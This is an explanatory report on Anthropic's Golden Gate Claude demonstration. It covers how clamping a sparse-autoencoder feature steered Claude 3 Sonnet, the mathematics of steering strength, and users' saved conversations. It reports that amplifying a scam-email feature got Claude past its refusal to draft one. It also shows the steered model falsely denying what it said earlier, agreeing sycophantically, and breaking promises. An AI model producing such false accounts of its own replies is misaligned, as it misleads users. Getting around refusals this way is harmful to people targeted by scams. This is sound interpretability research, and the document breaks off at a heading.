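# Golden Gate Claude: Anthropic's public demonstration of steering a language model from the inside

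## What was Golden Gate Claude?

Golden Gate Claude was a modified version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anyone could talk to it on the company's website for about 24 hours in May 2024. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that appeared when a text or picture had to do with San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. In the public version, they held that pattern far above its normal level, and the model worked the bridge into its answers to almost any question. This interested people who study how such models work and how to control them, because the researchers had not instructed or trained the model to mention the bridge.

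### From the paper to the public version

The demonstration grew out of a research paper published on Tuesday 21 May. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported extracting millions of such patterns, called features, from Claude 3 Sonnet. Eight months earlier the same team had extracted features from a very small language model, but it was unclear whether the technique would work on a model of commercial size.

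The bridge was already one of the paper's prominent examples. Claude would normally answer a question about its physical form by saying that it is an AI model and has none. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". Anthropic reported this reply in its companion post for general readers, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, and VentureBeat carried the exchange the day the paper came out.

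Two days later, on 23 May, Anthropic published a short announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), inviting everyone to try the altered model on claude.ai, the company's chat site, by clicking a Golden Gate logo on the right-hand side of the page. Anthropic filed the announcement under "Product", and it contains no measurements; the research is in the paper of 21 May. Some coverage confused the two publications. TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products, described *Golden Gate Claude* as a research document released on 23 May.

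Anthropic's announcement gives three examples. If asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would likely say that it looked like the bridge. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show the behaviour at its most charming and don't show how often replies were useless.

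In its announcement, Anthropic called the model a research demonstration only and warned that it might behave in unexpected, "even jarring", ways. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) tried it on 24 May and got a pretzel recipe that called for bridge bricks. He also copied the notice below the reply, which described the model as experimental and added, "Don't expect 'reasonable' responses from this model."

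Soon afterward, Willison added an update that the model seemed to be gone, about 24 hours after its release. Anthropic's update to its announcement gives the same figure, "a 24-hour period". The company had offered the model "for a short time" from the start, so the withdrawal appears to have been planned rather than a reaction to a problem.

### What Anthropic wanted people to see

Anthropic said its goal was to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, as opposed to what comes out of it. There was also an argument behind the goal. If researchers can find a feature, alter it, and get the change in behaviour that their reading of the feature predicts, they have some reason to think they are beginning to understand how the model works.

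For that argument to carry weight, Anthropic had to set aside two ordinary ways of getting a chatbot to go on about a bridge:

- A system prompt is text that a company attaches to every conversation. With one of these, Claude could have been told to pretend to be a bridge, and the result would have been play-acting.
- Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. As Anthropic put it, the outcome is a new black box that tweaks the behaviour of the old one.

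Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude through what it called "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, rather than through prompting or fine-tuning.

The intervention can fairly be called precise because it singled out one feature among millions, but its results were much less precise. The model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in response to both a question about ten dollars and a request for a love story, and Anthropic told users not to expect reasonable answers. Changing a model's output by raising or lowering features while it runs is called feature steering. The main practical question about it is whether anyone can alter a feature and get an equally narrow change in behaviour.

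Anthropic ended the announcement by saying that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous computer code, criminal activity or deception, and that with further research this could help make models safer. A bridge was a safer choice than these features for a public demonstration. In the companion post, Anthropic reported that strengthening a feature that responds to scam emails had led Claude to draft one, which it normally refuses to do.

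*Unlocking AI understanding*, a later, undated Anthropic information sheet for businesses, presents the demonstration as pointing to a future in which users have "much stronger ability to steer AI models". The 2024 announcement made claims about understanding models and presented safety as a hope, but did not offer users more control. Understanding and control require different evidence. A vivid effect is some evidence that a feature matters inside the model, but a customer who wants to control a model also needs to know that the rest of its behaviour stays intact.

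### Which model it was

Anthropic has used the name Sonnet for a series of models. Templeton and colleagues specify in a footnote that they studied Claude 3 Sonnet version 3.0, released on 4 March 2024, the exact model in production when they wrote the paper. It was the fine-tuned model, which Anthropic had trained beyond raw text prediction to act as an assistant. According to Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter, Sonnet powered the free tier of claude.ai at its launch, while the larger Claude 3 Opus was for paying subscribers. People who clicked the bridge logo were therefore talking to an altered copy of a working commercial product.

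It was not Anthropic's best model, though. The paper calls it "medium-sized" and withholds the actual size for safety and competitive reasons. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the technical description that accompanied the release, lists three models, with Opus as the most capable, Sonnet as a combination of skill and speed, and Haiku as the cheapest. The gap between the top two was considerable:

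| | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, five worked examples given) | 86.8% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50.4% | 40.4% | 33.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH, four worked examples given) | 61% | 40.5% | 40.9% |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $15 / $75 | $3 / $15 | $0.25 / $1.25 |

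The scores are Anthropic's own, and Willison (2024) noted the prices on the day of the launch in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*. Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Opus and did no better on the mathematics test than the smallest model in the family.

Golden Gate Claude was a "frontier model", a phrase people use for the most capable systems of the day, only in a qualified sense. Sonnet, the model it was built on, belonged to a leading family and was in everyday commercial use, but Anthropic was also selling a clearly stronger model from the same family. Anthropic accurately described Sonnet at the time as "a modern, production-grade large language model", a phrase Axios quoted in its report on the research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise calls it "a medium-sized commercial model" in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and adds that the larger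 models behind the company's most capable products are more complicated still. The methods that worked on Sonnet in 2024 may therefore not work on those models.

Anthropic has since retired the model. Its *Model deprecations* schedule shows that it notified developers on 21 January 2025 and set 21 July 2025 as the retirement date on its own platforms. Anthropic says it will preserve the weights of its old models for the long term. But this model was always proprietary, so outsiders have to use a different one to repeat the experiment.

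### What it means to turn a feature up

The rest of this report relies on a few terms, which are easiest to explain by following a piece of text through the model.

A language model handles text in **tokens**, which are words or fragments of words. Claude predicts the next token from the whole conversation so far, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. It cannot revise what it has already written.

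The model turns the incoming text into a prediction through a stack of **layers**, each of which does a round of calculation and passes its results on. The numbers these calculations produce are called **activations**, and they differ for every text, while the weights stay the same. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the **residual stream**, which every layer reads from and adds to. Templeton and colleagues measured the residual stream halfway up the stack because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and because it took less computation to work with than the larger sets of numbers inside the layers.

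A researcher learns very little by looking at those numbers one at a time, because a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge is spread over many of them, and each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers call this overlap superposition, and the usual explanation is that it lets a model represent more concepts than it has numbers. Anthropic compares the numbers to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until they are combined with others.

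A **feature** is one of these combinations. More exactly, it is a direction in the model's activations that appears to stand for one concept. A direction here is a fixed set of proportions: this number up a lot, that one down slightly, and so on along the list. The more of that mixture the residual stream contains at a given token, the more strongly the feature is active. (Anthropic's announcement speaks of "a specific combination of neurons", which is good enough for most purposes. A neuron, strictly speaking, is a unit inside a layer, and the researchers were working with directions in the residual stream.)

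To find the features, the team used a **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, a small separate network trained to rewrite the big model's activations in terms of features. The first half of the SAE converts the list of numbers at a token into a far longer list, with one entry for each feature in its dictionary. The second half uses those entries to approximate the original numbers. Training penalizes the SAE both for inaccuracy and for the features it uses, so it learns to use only a few at a time, which is why it is called sparse. The bridge feature came from the largest of three SAEs, which had about 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active at any one token. The rebuilt numbers never match the originals exactly, and researchers call the difference the **reconstruction error**.

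The SAE produces numbered entries without a list of concepts to look for. People (or other language models) then name each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The bridge feature was unusually easy to name. Nearly all the texts that activated it most strongly referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also responded to text about the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the SAE on text alone. Even so, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is a human label for a direction, and one reason to intervene on a feature is to check whether its label is accurate.

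Normally, how active a feature is depends on the text, so the bridge feature would be at or near zero in a conversation about pretzels. To turn it up, the researchers add more of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model is running. The later layers then receive roughly the numbers they would get if the text were more intensely about the bridge than any real text is. They process these numbers as usual, which shifts the model's prediction for each token. The weights don't change, so removing the intervention restores ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet.

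Golden Gate Claude relied on a form of steering called **clamping**, which fixes the feature at a chosen value regardless of the text. In the paper's experiment where the model claimed to be the bridge, that value was ten times the feature's normal maximum. Anthropic did not give a figure for the public version in its announcement.

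## How does clamping a feature change what the model says?

Clamping changes one list of numbers halfway through the model for each token, and the model otherwise runs as usual. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides both the direction of the change and the unit in which Anthropic's researchers measured its strength.

### Where the bridge direction comes from

The residual stream at a single token is a list **x** of *D* numbers, where *D* is the width of the model. Before training the SAE, Templeton and colleagues multiplied all the activations by one constant, chosen so that the squared length of **x** (the sum of the squares of its numbers) equals *D* on average. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal Anthropic research notes from the month before, explains that this scaling makes a training penalty of a given size mean the same thing in models of different sizes.

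The first half of the SAE, the encoder, gives every feature *i* a value:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of *D* learned numbers. The encoder multiplies each one by the matching number in **x**, sums the products, and adds a learned offset *b*ᵢ. ReLU turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A feature is therefore either off, at zero, or on by some positive amount.

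The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of **x** from those values:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

*F* is the number of features, **d**ᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature *i*, and **b** is a learned starting point that is the same for every token. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the training text:

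$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The squared term is the size of the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ, which the team set to 5, controls how much accuracy to trade for using fewer features. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise make the feature values tiny and the directions very long, which would produce the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

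For analysis, the team scales every feature's direction to length 1 and multiplies the feature's value by the direction's original length. A feature with a value of 8 then contributes a vector of length 8, which simplifies the arithmetic below.

The researchers trained three of these dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet:

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 | 33,554,432 |
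| Dead features | about 2% | about 35% | about 65% |
| Features left over (calculated from the rows above) | 1.0 million | 2.7 million | 11.7 million |

The team counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary has eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many live features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is entry 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary.

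All three dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active features per token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations from one token to the next, so up to 35% is missing from the SAE's account of what the model is computing. As the next part explains, the researchers didn't feed the reconstruction back into the model unmodified, which would have been a serious problem for steering.

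Another reason for working at the middle layer was that the residual stream there is the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. If several of those layers each represent part of a concept, the parts are combined in the residual stream, where an SAE may be able to find them. An SAE trained at this layer can't find concepts that later layers help to build.

The training text resembled part of the material Anthropic originally used to train Claude, but it contained no chat transcripts. So when the paper gives a strength as a multiple of a feature's maximum, that maximum is the highest value the feature reached in ordinary web-style text, which may differ from its maximum in a conversation with a user.

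### The intervention, step by step

Templeton and colleagues describe their procedure in an appendix. For one feature *i* and one chosen value *c*, it runs like this:

1. The model processes the text as usual up to the middle layer, which gives **x** at each token.
2. The SAE computes the feature values and the reconstruction. Subtracting the reconstruction from **x** leaves the error, **e**.
3. The researchers overwrite the value of feature *i* with *c*. Every other feature keeps its value.
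4. The decoder builds a new reconstruction from the altered values, and the researchers add **e** back, unchanged.
5. The remaining layers run on the result and produce the prediction for the next token.

They do this for every input and at every token position, which includes the user's question as well as the reply.

It sounds like major surgery, with millions of features going in and out, but nearly all of it cancels. The new reconstruction differs from the old one only in the contribution of feature *i*, which used to be *f*ᵢ(**x**) times its direction and is now *c* times its direction:

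$$\mathbf{x}' = \underbrace{\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + c\,\mathbf{d}_i}_{\text{new reconstruction}} + \mathbf{e}$$

Since the old reconstruction plus the error is just **x**, this becomes:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping a feature to a value *c* is the same as adding its direction to the residual stream, scaled by *c* minus the feature's current value.

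The missing 35% did no harm because the researchers added the error back. Whatever the SAE fails to capture passes through unchanged, and if *c* happens to equal the feature's current value, the model behaves exactly as it would without an SAE. If they had dropped the error, the SAE's mistakes would have reached the later layers at every token, and nobody could have told whether a strange reply came from clamping the bridge feature or from bad reconstruction. Other groups have used the same safeguard. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and also passed the altered reconstruction plus the error to the next layer.

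The millions of other features also drop out of the formula. Once someone has trained the SAE and found the right feature, clamping it requires only its direction, the encoder parameters used to compute its current value, and a value for *c*.

The intervention sets the bridge feature to *c* whatever the text is about, so the amount it adds varies. It adds the full *c* at a word like "flour", where the feature is at zero, and less in the middle of a sentence about the bridge, where the feature is already on. Because the feature now has the same value in a recipe as in a guidebook to San Francisco, it no longer carries any information about the text. Only other features can give the later layers information about whether the bridge is really the topic.

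*Evaluating feature steering*, Anthropic's October 2024 follow-up on the same model, describes the method more simply as adding a constant in the direction of the feature. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent at high settings. If *c* is ten times the maximum and the feature would otherwise be within its normal range, the amount added is always between nine and ten times the maximum.

A researcher can also choose a negative *c*, although the encoder never produces a value below zero. This pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction.

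Clamping the feature shifts each prediction directly, and it also influences later predictions through the words the model has already written. The layers before the midpoint are unaffected at first, but once the model writes "Golden Gate" in its reply, they process those words like any other text in the conversation.

### Which strengths worked

The paper contains a number of steering examples besides the bridge, and the settings differ a good deal:

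| Feature | Setting (multiple of its maximum) | What changed in Claude's output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | It identified itself as the bridge |
| Scam emails | 10 | It wrote a scam email that it normally refuses to write |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | It mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have |
| Addition in code | 5 | It treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as adding them, and answered 3 |
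| Sycophantic praise | 5 | It lavished praise on a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Errors in code | 3 | It produced an error message for code that was correct |
| Errors in code | −5 | It gave the output that faulty code would have had without the bug |
| Internal conflict | 2 | It admitted that it could not really "forget" a word on request |
| Assistant dialogue | −2 | It described itself as a person |

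All of these settings are outside the feature's natural range, which runs from zero to its maximum. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results usually required values that never occurred in the SAE's training data, and that the strength needed varied from feature to feature. They mostly experimented with values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

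It's a little odd that clamping the feature within its natural range has so little effect. If the feature represents the bridge, setting it to its natural maximum should make the model act as it does when the bridge is the topic. The researchers suspect that the effect is weak because they change only one feature at a time. Text about the bridge would normally activate a group of related features together, such as those for San Francisco and famous landmarks, so a single feature would have to be set far above its natural range to make up for the others. They report no test of this explanation.

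The training penalty on feature values may also contribute. It pushes all the values down a bit, so SAEs systematically underestimate how active their features are, a known flaw that the paper calls shrinkage. The measured maximum is therefore somewhat too low, and ten times that maximum is less extreme than it sounds. Shrinkage alone probably doesn't explain a factor of ten.

### A worked example

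To illustrate the sizes involved, suppose Claude 3 Sonnet has a width of 8,192 and the bridge feature has a maximum of 8. Both numbers are invented, because Anthropic has not published the real ones.

With Anthropic's scaling, a typical activation then has a length of about 90, the square root of 8,192. Suppose also that the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so that the feature starts at zero and its direction is at right angles to everything in **x**. One more assumption concerns the later layers. Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, so a large addition makes everything else in the stream proportionally smaller. If Sonnet does this too, the sums come out as follows:

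| Strength | Length of the added vector | Compared with the activation's own length | What remains of the original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum | 8 | 0.09 | over 99% |
| 3 × maximum | 24 | 0.27 | 97% |
| 10 × maximum | 80 | 0.88 | 75% |
| 100 × maximum | 800 | 8.8 | 11% |

Clamped at its natural maximum, the bridge feature makes a small addition to a long vector. At three times the maximum, the addition is noticeable, but the later layers still receive the rest of the message almost intact. At ten times, it is nearly as large as everything else combined at every token, including unrelated ones like "flour" and "love". The question is still present at three quarters of its usual strength, which is consistent with the model answering it but bringing the bridge into the answer. At a hundred times, hardly any of the question is left, and the vectors for different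 tokens are almost identical, which would explain why the model keeps predicting the same token.

Overlap between features makes this worse. A model with more features than dimensions can't keep all their directions at right angles, so a push along one direction also pushes slightly along many others. In 8,192 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1%. A vector of length 80, ten times the maximum of 8, then pushes an unrelated feature by a bit under 1, which is small compared with that maximum. A vector of length 800 pushes it by almost 9, so thousands of unrelated features would shift, up or down at random, by about as much as they ever do naturally. Features with related meanings overlap more, so even a vector of length 80 could move them substantially.

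The example depends on the invented maximum. If the real maximum were 30, a setting of ten would add a vector more than three times as long as the activation itself, and the model would probably have produced nonsense. At that setting the model in fact claimed fluently to be a bridge, which is weak evidence that the true ratio is closer to the one in the table.

Because the same number can mean such different things, researchers increasingly state strength relative to the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives the length of the added vector as a fraction of the current activation's length and tests fractions from 0 to 1. It notes that a fixed amount could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Units vary even among papers on clamping. O'Brien and colleagues settled on clamp values of 10 and 12 for Phi-3 Mini, but these are raw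 feature values, so their 10 is not comparable to Anthropic's 10.

### Why too much steering ends in repetition

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives some mathematical support for the observation that moderate steering works and extreme steering doesn't. It analyses a very simplified language model in which a single matrix turns the activation into a score for each possible next token. The model converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

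In such a model, adding α times a steering vector raises each token's score by α times some fixed number, which one could call the token's pull. Tokens closely tied to the concept have a large pull. Suppose that a model is about to name a place for a Sunday walk and has three options: "park", with no pull, "bridge", with a pull of 1, and "Golden", with a pull of 2. With invented starting probabilities, the results are:

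| α | "park" | "bridge" | "Golden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 6 | under 1% | 2% | 98% |

As α increases, the probability of "bridge" rises at first and then falls nearly to zero, although the steering favours it throughout. A token's probability rises only while its pull is greater than the average pull of the tokens the model is likely to choose. That average increases with α and exceeds the pull of one token after another, until only the token with the greatest pull is still becoming more likely.

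Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost all tokens in their model follow this rise and fall, and that tokens outside the target concept peak before tokens inside it. Between these peaks is a useful range of steering strengths, where the concept has become likely but the probabilities haven't yet concentrated on a few tokens. The peak also shifts with the text, so no single strength is ideal for every prompt.

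The proof assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept, which the paper describes as unrealistic, and its steering vectors come from comparing two sets of example texts rather than from an SAE. But the paper also includes tests of the predictions on eleven real language models, and the end state it describes looks a lot like the endless repetition Anthropic saw at a hundred times the maximum.

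*Evaluating feature steering* has the best measurements of how clamping strength affects Claude 3 Sonnet itself. Anthropic took 29 features from the 34-million-feature dictionary, set each to nine strengths between −20 and 20, and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. A test on biomedical research questions gave similar results. The safe range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the team.

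This result measures something different from the earlier finding that the necessary strength varies by feature, so the two may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. The strength needed to produce an interesting effect may well depend on the concept, but the strength at which the model gets worse at everything may depend mostly on the length of the added vector. This explanation is a guess, and it requires the features to have roughly similar maxima.

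The 29 features related to social bias and political views, and none was the bridge feature. If the bridge feature behaves like them, the paper's setting of ten was well outside the range in which Claude kept its general abilities.

A common explanation for the damage is that strong steering produces activations that the later layers have never processed before. Anthropic's team wrote that its method may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" from the model's perspective. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formal hypothesis. It assumes that training confines a model's activations to a limited region, and that the later layers become less reliable the farther an activation lies outside it. Curves derived from these assumptions closely fit the paper's measurements on two open models. This is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish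 that the region exists in the proposed form.

### The setting of the public version

Anthropic appears never to have disclosed how strongly it clamped the feature on claude.ai. It may have used ten times the feature's maximum activation, as in the paper, or it may just as well have chosen a lower value to keep the conversations readable. Users' transcripts make clear only that the setting was far below the level at which the model repeats a single token.

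### How this differs from a system prompt and from fine-tuning

Suppose a system prompt tells Claude to pretend to be the Golden Gate Bridge. The model processes the prompt as text, starting at the first layer. The bridge feature activates where the bridge is mentioned, and features for instructions and role play presumably activate too. When the model writes its reply, it draws on all of this through attention, which lets the calculations at one token use information from earlier tokens. Text produces all of these activations, so the bridge feature stays within the range that text can produce.

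A clamped model receives no such text. The bridge feature is on at every token, at a level no text in the SAE's training data produced, and nothing in the conversation accounts for it. There's no instruction for the model to follow, quote or interpret. Nor can the person steering attach conditions. A prompt can ask Claude to bring up the bridge only in answers about travel, whereas a clamped value is the same for travel, tax returns and pretzels. (One could write a program that switches the clamp on and off, but then the program would be making the decision.)

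The comparison with fine-tuning is closer than Anthropic's announcement suggests. A typical calculation inside a layer multiplies the incoming numbers **h** by a matrix of weights **W** and adds a fixed list of numbers **b**, known as a bias. Xu and colleagues write both methods as changes to this one formula:

$$\text{fine-tuning: } (\mathbf{W} + \Delta\mathbf{W})\,\mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{b} + \Delta\mathbf{b}) \qquad\quad \text{steering: } \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{b} + m\mathbf{v})$$

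Here **v** is a steering vector and *m* is its strength. Steering changes only the bias. At a hypothetical width of 8,192, the bias has 8,192 numbers, while a single square weight matrix has about 67 million.

Fine-tuning's larger change can also teach a model to behave differently in different situations, because the change is multiplied by **h** and its effect therefore depends on the text. Steering adds the same vector whatever the text is. Clamping is a slight exception because it first subtracts the feature's current value, but when the feature is off, clamping is exactly a change of bias.

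Clamping leaves the model's weights unchanged and fine-tuning alters them, but this is partly a difference in where the change is stored. An engineer could add the bridge vector permanently to a bias in the middle of the model. In any conversation that hadn't touched on the bridge, the first token of the reply would then have the same probabilities as under clamping. Clamping is easier to undo and adjust, since one number controls it. The more important difference is how people arrive at the change. In fine-tuning, they supply examples, and the training process makes millions of small adjustments that nobody has examined individually, whereas in clamping they pick one direction they have already examined and know exactly what they added.

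Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, fine-tuning of selected weights, and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of new weights, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They scaled each change up and down and measured how strongly the model leaned toward the target concept and how well it could still produce a coherent answer to the task. The curves for all three methods had much the same shape. The lean toward the concept grew with strength and then levelled off, while the ability to do the task was highest near zero strength and declined from there.

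## What did users see go wrong?

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun Golden Gate Claude, so the evidence about its behaviour consists mainly of conversations that users copied during the 24 hours it was online. These can show which kinds of failure occurred but not how often, because people tend to post funny conversations and have little reason to screenshot successful help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic appears to have published no logs or failure rates. The closest thing to a number is the statement in its announcement that replies to "most queries" started to mention the bridge.

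Two first-hand records, both from 24 May 2024, are detailed enough to use. Willison posted a complete recipe and one line from another answer. The other record, *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), is a whole conversation saved on the code-sharing site GitHub. It contains 15 replies from the model and starts with the model's greeting, without any message that may have prompted it. The user spent most of the conversation trying to catch the model out. The title suggests there were further rounds. Neither record includes ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet's answers to the same questions, which would have shown how many of the errors were new.

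Between them, the two records contain five kinds of failure:

- The bridge turned up in tasks that had nothing to do with it.
- The model gave confused accounts of what it was and where it was.
- It denied having mentioned the bridge when it had.
- It agreed not to mention the bridge and then did.
- It admitted the lapse and repeated it.

(Words such as "denied" and "agreed" describe the text of the replies here. They don't imply that the model believed or intended anything.)

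### The bridge in unrelated tasks

Willison asked the model for names for a pet pelican. It first suggested "Golden Gate" as a fitting name for a pelican "with its striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". The name is usable, but the reason for it is nonsense because the model gave the bird the bridge's properties. Willison quoted only this suggestion, so the rest of the list may have been ordinary.

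His recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels went wrong more thoroughly. The ingredients include plausible amounts of flour, sugar and chocolate chips, but also a gallon of seawater and a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks", or other bricks if these are unavailable. The first step is to dissolve a tablespoon of salt in warm water, then let the fog roll in over the bridge. The cook then lays a length of the bridge out flat, shapes the dough into bricks, and crosses over the bridge in a hot air balloon or helicopter to help keep it orange. The last steps are to melt the chocolate in seawater, pour it over the bridge and bricks, and let everything dry so that pedestrians can still walk across.

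The word "pretzel" never appears after the recipe's title, and no step involves baking the dough. The bridge starts as one strange ingredient, but by the final step it has replaced the pretzels Willison had asked for, and the dish is called a "chocolate covered Golden Gate Bridge experience".

The recipe is still internally consistent. The bricks in the ingredient list reappear in the method, and the chocolate is correctly added at the end. This looks more like a model continuing sensibly from its own bad start than like random damage.

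### Confusion about what it was and where it was

In the conversation that riceissa saved, the model begins by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge on a beautiful spring day and describing clear views and people walking, running and biking.

When the user asked Golden Gate Claude who it was, it correctly answered that it was Claude, an artificial intelligence made by Anthropic, with no physical form. But it added that it could "perceive the world around me" and was particularly fascinated by the bridge.

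This is milder than the behaviour in Anthropic's paper, where the clamped model claimed to be the bridge. The researchers had asked a different question, about the model's physical form, and that may fully explain the difference. Anthropic may also have used a lower steering strength on the public site, but a single answer isn't enough to tell.

The model's confusion about place lasted longer than its confusion about identity. Throughout the conversation it kept the name Claude and, whenever the user asked who it was, said that Anthropic had made it, but it also kept reporting the local weather.

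### False denials

The user next asked why the model was obsessed with the bridge. The model replied that it wasn't, and that its role was to provide information about notable landmarks. The denial would have been true of ordinary Claude, but the landmark role was made up, since Claude is a general assistant.

The user then asked why, in that case, it kept mentioning the bridge. The model opened with "You're absolutely right" and agreed with something the user had not said, namely that it did *not* keep mentioning the bridge. It called the impression an illusion and backed this up with two claims that anyone can check by scrolling up:

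- It claimed that its first response had not mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge at all and had "only described views of the iconic bridge". The second sentence of that response had welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge by name.
- It claimed that, when the user asked who it was, it had whimsically pretended to be in San Francisco. In that answer it had actually placed itself "in the cloud as computer code".

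The denial contains the bridge's full name four times. It ends with an offer to stop mentioning the bridge, which makes little sense if the model had not been mentioning it.

At least one other user, Jskf, complained that the steering "breaks the model too much" because it made the model misread questions as well as pulling answers toward the topic. The complaint appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), which collects posts about the research and the public model. Jskf gave no example there, but the answer that begins by agreeing with a statement nobody had made is a plausible example.

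These denials are arguably a worse failure than the pretzel recipe, where the call for a helicopter was an obvious mistake. A false account of an earlier reply sounds plausible, so a user has to go back and check to find out that it's wrong.

### A promise the model couldn't keep

The user accepted the offer and proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for its next ten responses.

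The model agreed not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge", which itself broke the rule. It also suggested talking about other landmarks instead, which would have been a decent way to keep to the rule. But the user wanted to play with San Francisco and the bridge specifically, and asked whether the model was ready. The model restated only the part of the rule about the bridge, and named San Francisco twice in doing so. The user did not object to these mentions.

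Then the user asked the model how it was doing. It answered that it had been a bit concerned about the low fog that morning, but that the skies had cleared and the marine winds through the bay area were invigorating. This reply follows the wording of the rule, though not its intent. It is the only one of the 15 replies that neither names the city nor refers to a bridge.

The user then asked the model again who it was. It gave its name and its maker, then claimed it could digitally recreate "the iconic San Francisco landmarks" through its software and sensors. It ended by writing that it would try to say this "without mentioning the massive bridge this time".

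The user told the model it had lost the game. The model agreed and wrote that it couldn't resist mentioning the famous city. It then contradicted itself, saying it would stop trying to avoid San Francisco and the bridge and would be "more obedient going forward".

In the second round, the model promised to be extra careful. When the user asked where it was, it replied that it couldn't say, because that would involve discussing the iconic bridge. But it mentioned a bright orange colour and churning fog, which it said were hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. When the user asked why it had brought up San Francisco, it denied having done so in this round, and named the city again in the denial.

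The user closed the loophole by telling the model not to mention San Francisco, even to say that it wasn't there, and even if the user mentioned it first. The model replied that it had lost again and that avoiding the bridge was harder than it had expected. It promised not to mention the city or the bridge "at all" this time.

The third round lasted one reply. The user again asked the model where it was, and it described itself on the Pacific coastline, with cargo ships on the water, haze to the east and the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. (The geography is also wrong, because the bridge spans the mouth of San Francisco Bay and anyone who sees it to the west is inside the bay.) When the user pointed out that it had mentioned the bridge, the model wrote out a hearty laugh and replied that it clearly couldn't resist and might as well embrace the bridge.

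The rule had some effect, but it changed how the model referred to the bridge much more than whether it mentioned it. The model used the bridge's full name in all four of its replies before the game. After accepting the rule, it avoided the name until the user declared the first loss, writing "San Francisco's iconic bridge" or "the massive bridge" instead. In the second round it named the bridge once while promising not to, then went back to descriptions until the third round.

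### What the apologies are worth

The exchange suggests that the model apologized because the user told it that it had slipped, not necessarily because it noticed the lapses itself. When the user asked why it was obsessed, why it kept mentioning the bridge, and why it had mentioned San Francisco, it denied the premise each time. It admitted the slip all three times the user stated outright that it had made one. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user asserts would make the same admissions without checking anything.

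One remark doesn't fit this account. The model wrote that it would try to avoid the massive bridge "this time" before anyone had accused it of breaking the game's rule. It may have been keeping some track of its earlier replies, or "this time" may have been a stock phrase that happened to fit. We can't tell which from a conversation like this, though researchers have since run experiments on whether models detect steering.

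### What still worked

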